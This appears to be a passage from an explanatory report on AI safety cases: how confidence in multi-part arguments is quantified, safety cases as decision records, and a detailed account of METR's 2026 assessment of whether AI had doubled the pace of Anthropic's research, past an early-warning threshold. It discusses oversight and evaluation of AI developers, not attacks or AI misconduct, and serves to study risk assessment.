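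They also calculated how confident the developer would have to be in each of the fragment's seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the seven, so 95 percent overall requires about 99.3 percent for each. A more conservative method, which adds up the doubts about each component, gives almost the same answer. A full safety case with 50 components would need about 99.9 percent for each. Judgements about future events rarely justify such confidence. When Barrett and colleagues asked language models to play a panel of experts, the panel judged seven of eight possible defeaters to be between 62 and 73 percent likely to hold, though the developer could have reduced many of these with further work.

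Multiplying confidence perversely lowers a developer's score for making a hidden assumption explicit. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either calculation for general use. In their new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several supporting claims. All of them may have to hold if they cover different circumstances, but if they support the same conclusion in different ways, confidence can rise as evidence is added. The method uses Fréchet bounds, which limit a combined probability without assuming independence. For two arguments that each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. A developer who knows nothing about how the failures are related therefore can't count on any benefit from the second argument.

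Bloomfield and Rushby also separate a probability inside a claim from confidence in the claim. For example, a developer might be 90 percent confident in the claim that "the chance of crossing is at most 10 percent." Reporting only the 10 percent leaves out the doubt about the argument. Under the most conservative assumption, that crossing is certain if the claim is false, the overall chance of crossing is at most 19 percent. This method uses numbers only after reviewers have checked the logic and looked for defeaters, so a high score can't make up for a bad argument.

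### Safety cases as records of decisions

Even a careful estimate may arrive too late to make a system safer. Feakins and colleagues criticise frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment, when developers argue that a finished system is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, engineers build safety into an engine throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. Otherwise, a safety case may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

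In the running example, a developer who follows this advice would use the forecast to decide when to start preparing safeguards. Suppose the safeguards would be ready in time for 95 percent of crossings under the plateau and steady models, but only 85 percent under the accelerating model, which leaves less time. With the starting weights, the chance of crossing is 23.4 percent, and the chance of crossing before the safeguards are ready is about 3 percent. The accelerating model still accounts for about nine tenths of that 3 percent, so the developer should plan the work around that model's schedule.

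Meeting a numerical limit isn't always enough either. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of reducing them further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under that principle, a developer with an estimate of 9.8 percent and a limit of 10 percent would still have to take any cheap step that lowered the risk. A named risk owner would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

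Feakins and colleagues also ask who should decide which hazards a safety case covers. Some proposals count only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves out many smaller harms from the same faults. The choice of hazards limits a safety case before anyone chooses models or weights, and the frontier AI industry has no settled standards for deciding which hazards to include.

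## A disputed threshold at Anthropic in 2026

In the running example, weights of 4 and 5 percent on the accelerating model led to opposite decisions. Anthropic faced a real decision almost that close in 2026, when it had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of its AI research. The main public estimate of the speed-up was 1.9 times, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis. Most of the best evidence was confidential.

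### The threshold and Anthropic's August report

The threshold Cotra describes comes from Anthropic's July 2026 policy. It is met when progress is observed or expected at twice the fastest earlier rate and the automation of research, rather than extra computing power, is a plausible cause. Anthropic listed the threshold among recent policy changes in its August 2026 risk report, so the company was applying a definition only weeks old.

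Anthropic concluded in August that it had not met the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Part of its evidence was that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. The company also tracked its models' capabilities over time. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post about the risk report, notes that these capabilities were growing faster than linearly but had not reached the doubling.

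The share of code is weak evidence about the speed of research. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate that speed from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagreed. Even doubling researchers' output would not double progress, because experiments also need computing power.

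Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the risk report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since a speed-up of 1.2 is also less than two but would have left far more room for error.

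### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

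For the new assessment, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

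METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. It dated each model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees, so that it could place unreleased and released models on the same timeline. The scores gave METR several recent data points that outsiders didn't have.

The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

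METR then used judgement to combine the index with its interviews and the confidential evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

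The interviews alone could not have established how large the speed-up was. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

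### Two readings of the 1.4 estimate

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This kind of index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so adding other companies' models can also change the scores of Anthropic's models.

METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 comes from comparing recent progress with a baseline slower than the true one. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If so, adding the other models could make the index a poorer guide to Anthropic's progress, and 1.9 would be more reliable.

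The explanation about tuning is open to some doubt. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its *internal* benchmarks, which would inflate its own scores relative to Epoch's. Both explanations could be true of different benchmarks. Rerunning the same tests would not help much, because the disagreement is about how developers trained their models.

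### A one-time jump or a lasting change of pace

Mythos Preview scored so well that some of the apparent acceleration could be a one-time jump in capability. Such a jump wouldn't make later progress faster, so it would count for less towards a threshold about the rate of progress.

Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a jump at Mythos and no other change. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

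A jump combined with a smaller speed-up is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's graph with other trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. If the speed-up instead starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the figure is 1.69. The graph has large error bars, and dprkay does not treat these fits as the final answer. dprkay says progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate.

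If that account is right, METR's average was already out of date when METR published it. A straight-line fit will understate the latest growth rate if growth sped up over the year, and overstate it if the data include a jump.

### Research compute and AI's share of the credit

The threshold also depends on the cause of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training but not in that used for experiments, which a company has reason to expand as its researchers become more productive.

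Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.66 times as fast. If Anthropic also increases research compute 2.5-fold, the rate of progress rises by a further factor of 1.51, for a total of 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent.

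Applying that split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute, leaving 20 percent unexplained. METR's estimate exceeds the old rate by 0.9, and AI's contribution to that difference falls from about 0.7 to about 0.4.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, assuming that each additional unit costs the same. That cost probably rises, since the company has to buy more chips or divert them from training and customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. A rise that steep would mean Anthropic adjusted its compute very little, which Tadepalli finds implausible over a whole year.

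Part of the dispute may be about whether to attribute the acceleration to AI or to compute. AI made the extra experiments quick to set up, which gave Anthropic a reason to run them. Tadepalli considers it possible that METR therefore credited their results to AI. The threshold excludes acceleration from compute but only requires automation to be a *plausible* cause, which leaves it unclear how to count compute that became useful because of automation.

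The same question affects Cotra's estimate of how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She reasons that software is only one source of progress, so it must advance perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, researchers must be four to nine times as productive to achieve this if experimental compute stays on its old trend. Ideas also get harder to find when researchers use them up faster, which raises her guess to about 10 times.

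Cotra notes that this closely matches the staff's own figure of 12. But if research compute grew in step with researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli argues, a two- to threefold productivity gain would have been enough, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. The match is therefore only modest support for a tenfold gain.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold measures the speed of research and is meant to give warning before the danger arrives.

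Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She based this on a comparison of METR's findings with the policy. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She did have the October findings, whereas METR's review covered the July models.

Anthropic's position also changed. According to Cotra, the company said in an investor filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the November filing that Zinner compared with the Mythos 5.2 technical report, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

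The choice of baseline could change the answer even if everyone accepted the index. METR compared recent growth with an average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 10 percent above METR's baseline, the speed-up would be about 1.7 instead of 1.9. But AI may already have been helping by 2025, which would make METR's baseline too high and its speed-up too low.

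Expected progress also affects whether the threshold is met. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Someone who accepts that finding could judge the threshold met at a current speed-up of 1.9 or somewhat less.

### An illustration with two weighted estimates

METR did not publish a probability that the speed-up exceeded 2. The following calculation is an illustration of how one could combine its two estimates, and the curves and weights are assumptions. It treats 1.9 and 1.4 as rival estimates of the same speed-up and gives each a lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithm of the speed-up follows a bell curve. Each curve has its median at the estimate, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 sets the spread of both:

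σ = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.159

For a curve with median m, a speed-up of 2 lies (ln 2 − ln m) / σ standard deviations above the centre. This distance is 0.32 for the higher estimate and 2.24 for the lower one, so the chances of a speed-up above 2 are about 37 percent and 1 percent. A linear pool with equal weights gives about 19 percent. The table shows how other reasonable choices affect the result.

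| Calculation | Estimate of 1.9 | Estimate of 1.4 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 37 percent | 1 percent | 19 percent |
| Both spreads twice as wide | 44 percent | 13 percent | 28 percent |
| Higher curve centred on 2.05 | 56 percent | 1 percent | 29 percent |
| Threshold at 1.9 instead of 2 | 50 percent | 3 percent | 26 percent |

The wider spreads allow for choices that METR's interval leaves out. The centre of 2.05 is the midpoint of that interval on a logarithmic scale, and a symmetrical bell curve must be centred there to match both ends. Replacing the linear pool in the original calculation with a logarithmic one would reduce the combined chance to about 8 percent.

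No weighting of the original curves gives a chance above 37 percent. Someone who thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold must therefore be using different curves, other evidence or a broader reading of the policy. A developer that had to show the chance was below 10 percent would fail if it used either the linear average or the worst plausible estimate.

The illustration covers only whether the index rose twice as fast as before. It leaves out the cause of the acceleration, expected future progress and the difference between benchmark scores and overall capability. It also treats the two estimates as the only possibilities, although METR's other analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Both estimates depend on benchmarks that Anthropic's models have increasingly saturated.

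### What a public reader can check

METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Cotra says METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. Anthropic said it had redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could say where redactions had affected its findings, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

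Readers therefore cannot check the equal weights in the illustration. To favour 1.9 over 1.4, they would need to know whether Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or whether other developers had tuned their models more heavily. METR saw evidence that might bear on this and settled on about 2, which suggests that it gave the higher estimate more weight, but an outsider cannot tell how much more weight the evidence justified.

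The missing evidence could change the estimate substantially. If it were four times as likely when the speed-up exceeds 2 as when it doesn't, the 19 percent chance would rise to 49 percent. If it favoured the opposite conclusion by the same factor, the chance would fall to 6 percent. Readers who trust METR can lean towards the higher figure, but they would be relying on its reputation because they could not inspect its reasons.

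Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If the compute figures separate experiments from training over a long enough period, outsiders could test Tadepalli's argument directly. During METR's assessment, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.
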